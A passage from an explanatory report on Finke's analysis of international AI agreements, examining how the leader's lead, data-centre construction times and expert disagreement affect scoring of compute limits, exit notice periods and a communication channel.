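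The size of the leader's advantage is one of these. Finke says that if the leader mainly wants to reduce risk, a lead larger than the assumed seven months would let an agreement put more emphasis on accuracy and less on verifiability and precedent. This is probably because a leader with a long lead can wait for a careful judgement about safety, while one only weeks ahead wants a test that rivals cannot dispute. If a small lead moved verifiability to first place in the earlier scoring and accuracy to third, an end date and an absence of incidents would tie for first with 23 points each. Progress in preparedness, the winner under Finke's order, would have 21.

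The notice period for leaving the agreement is also sensitive to how long data centres take to build. Finke's four months is based on the fastest construction so far, but the fastest planned build of a one-gigawatt data centre would take twelve months. If an outsider needed a facility of that size to catch up, members could safely give much longer notice. If construction became faster, even four months might be too long.

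Researchers could test some of the judgements now by asking experts from several countries to grade the same proposals independently. Two people choosing at random among three grades would agree on about nine of the 26 grades in Finke's table, so agreement on only nine or ten would suggest that the grades mean very little. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which AI risks matter and how to address them, and expects many contradictory answers at first.

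Negotiators could use disagreements among experts to identify which assumptions to examine before signing, though agreement would not prove the experts right. Most of the answers about a compute limit depend on how far ahead the leader is, why it is ahead and how soon dangerous systems are likely to appear. The case for a channel depends less on these assumptions, because its drawbacks are small whether the lead is one month or two years.
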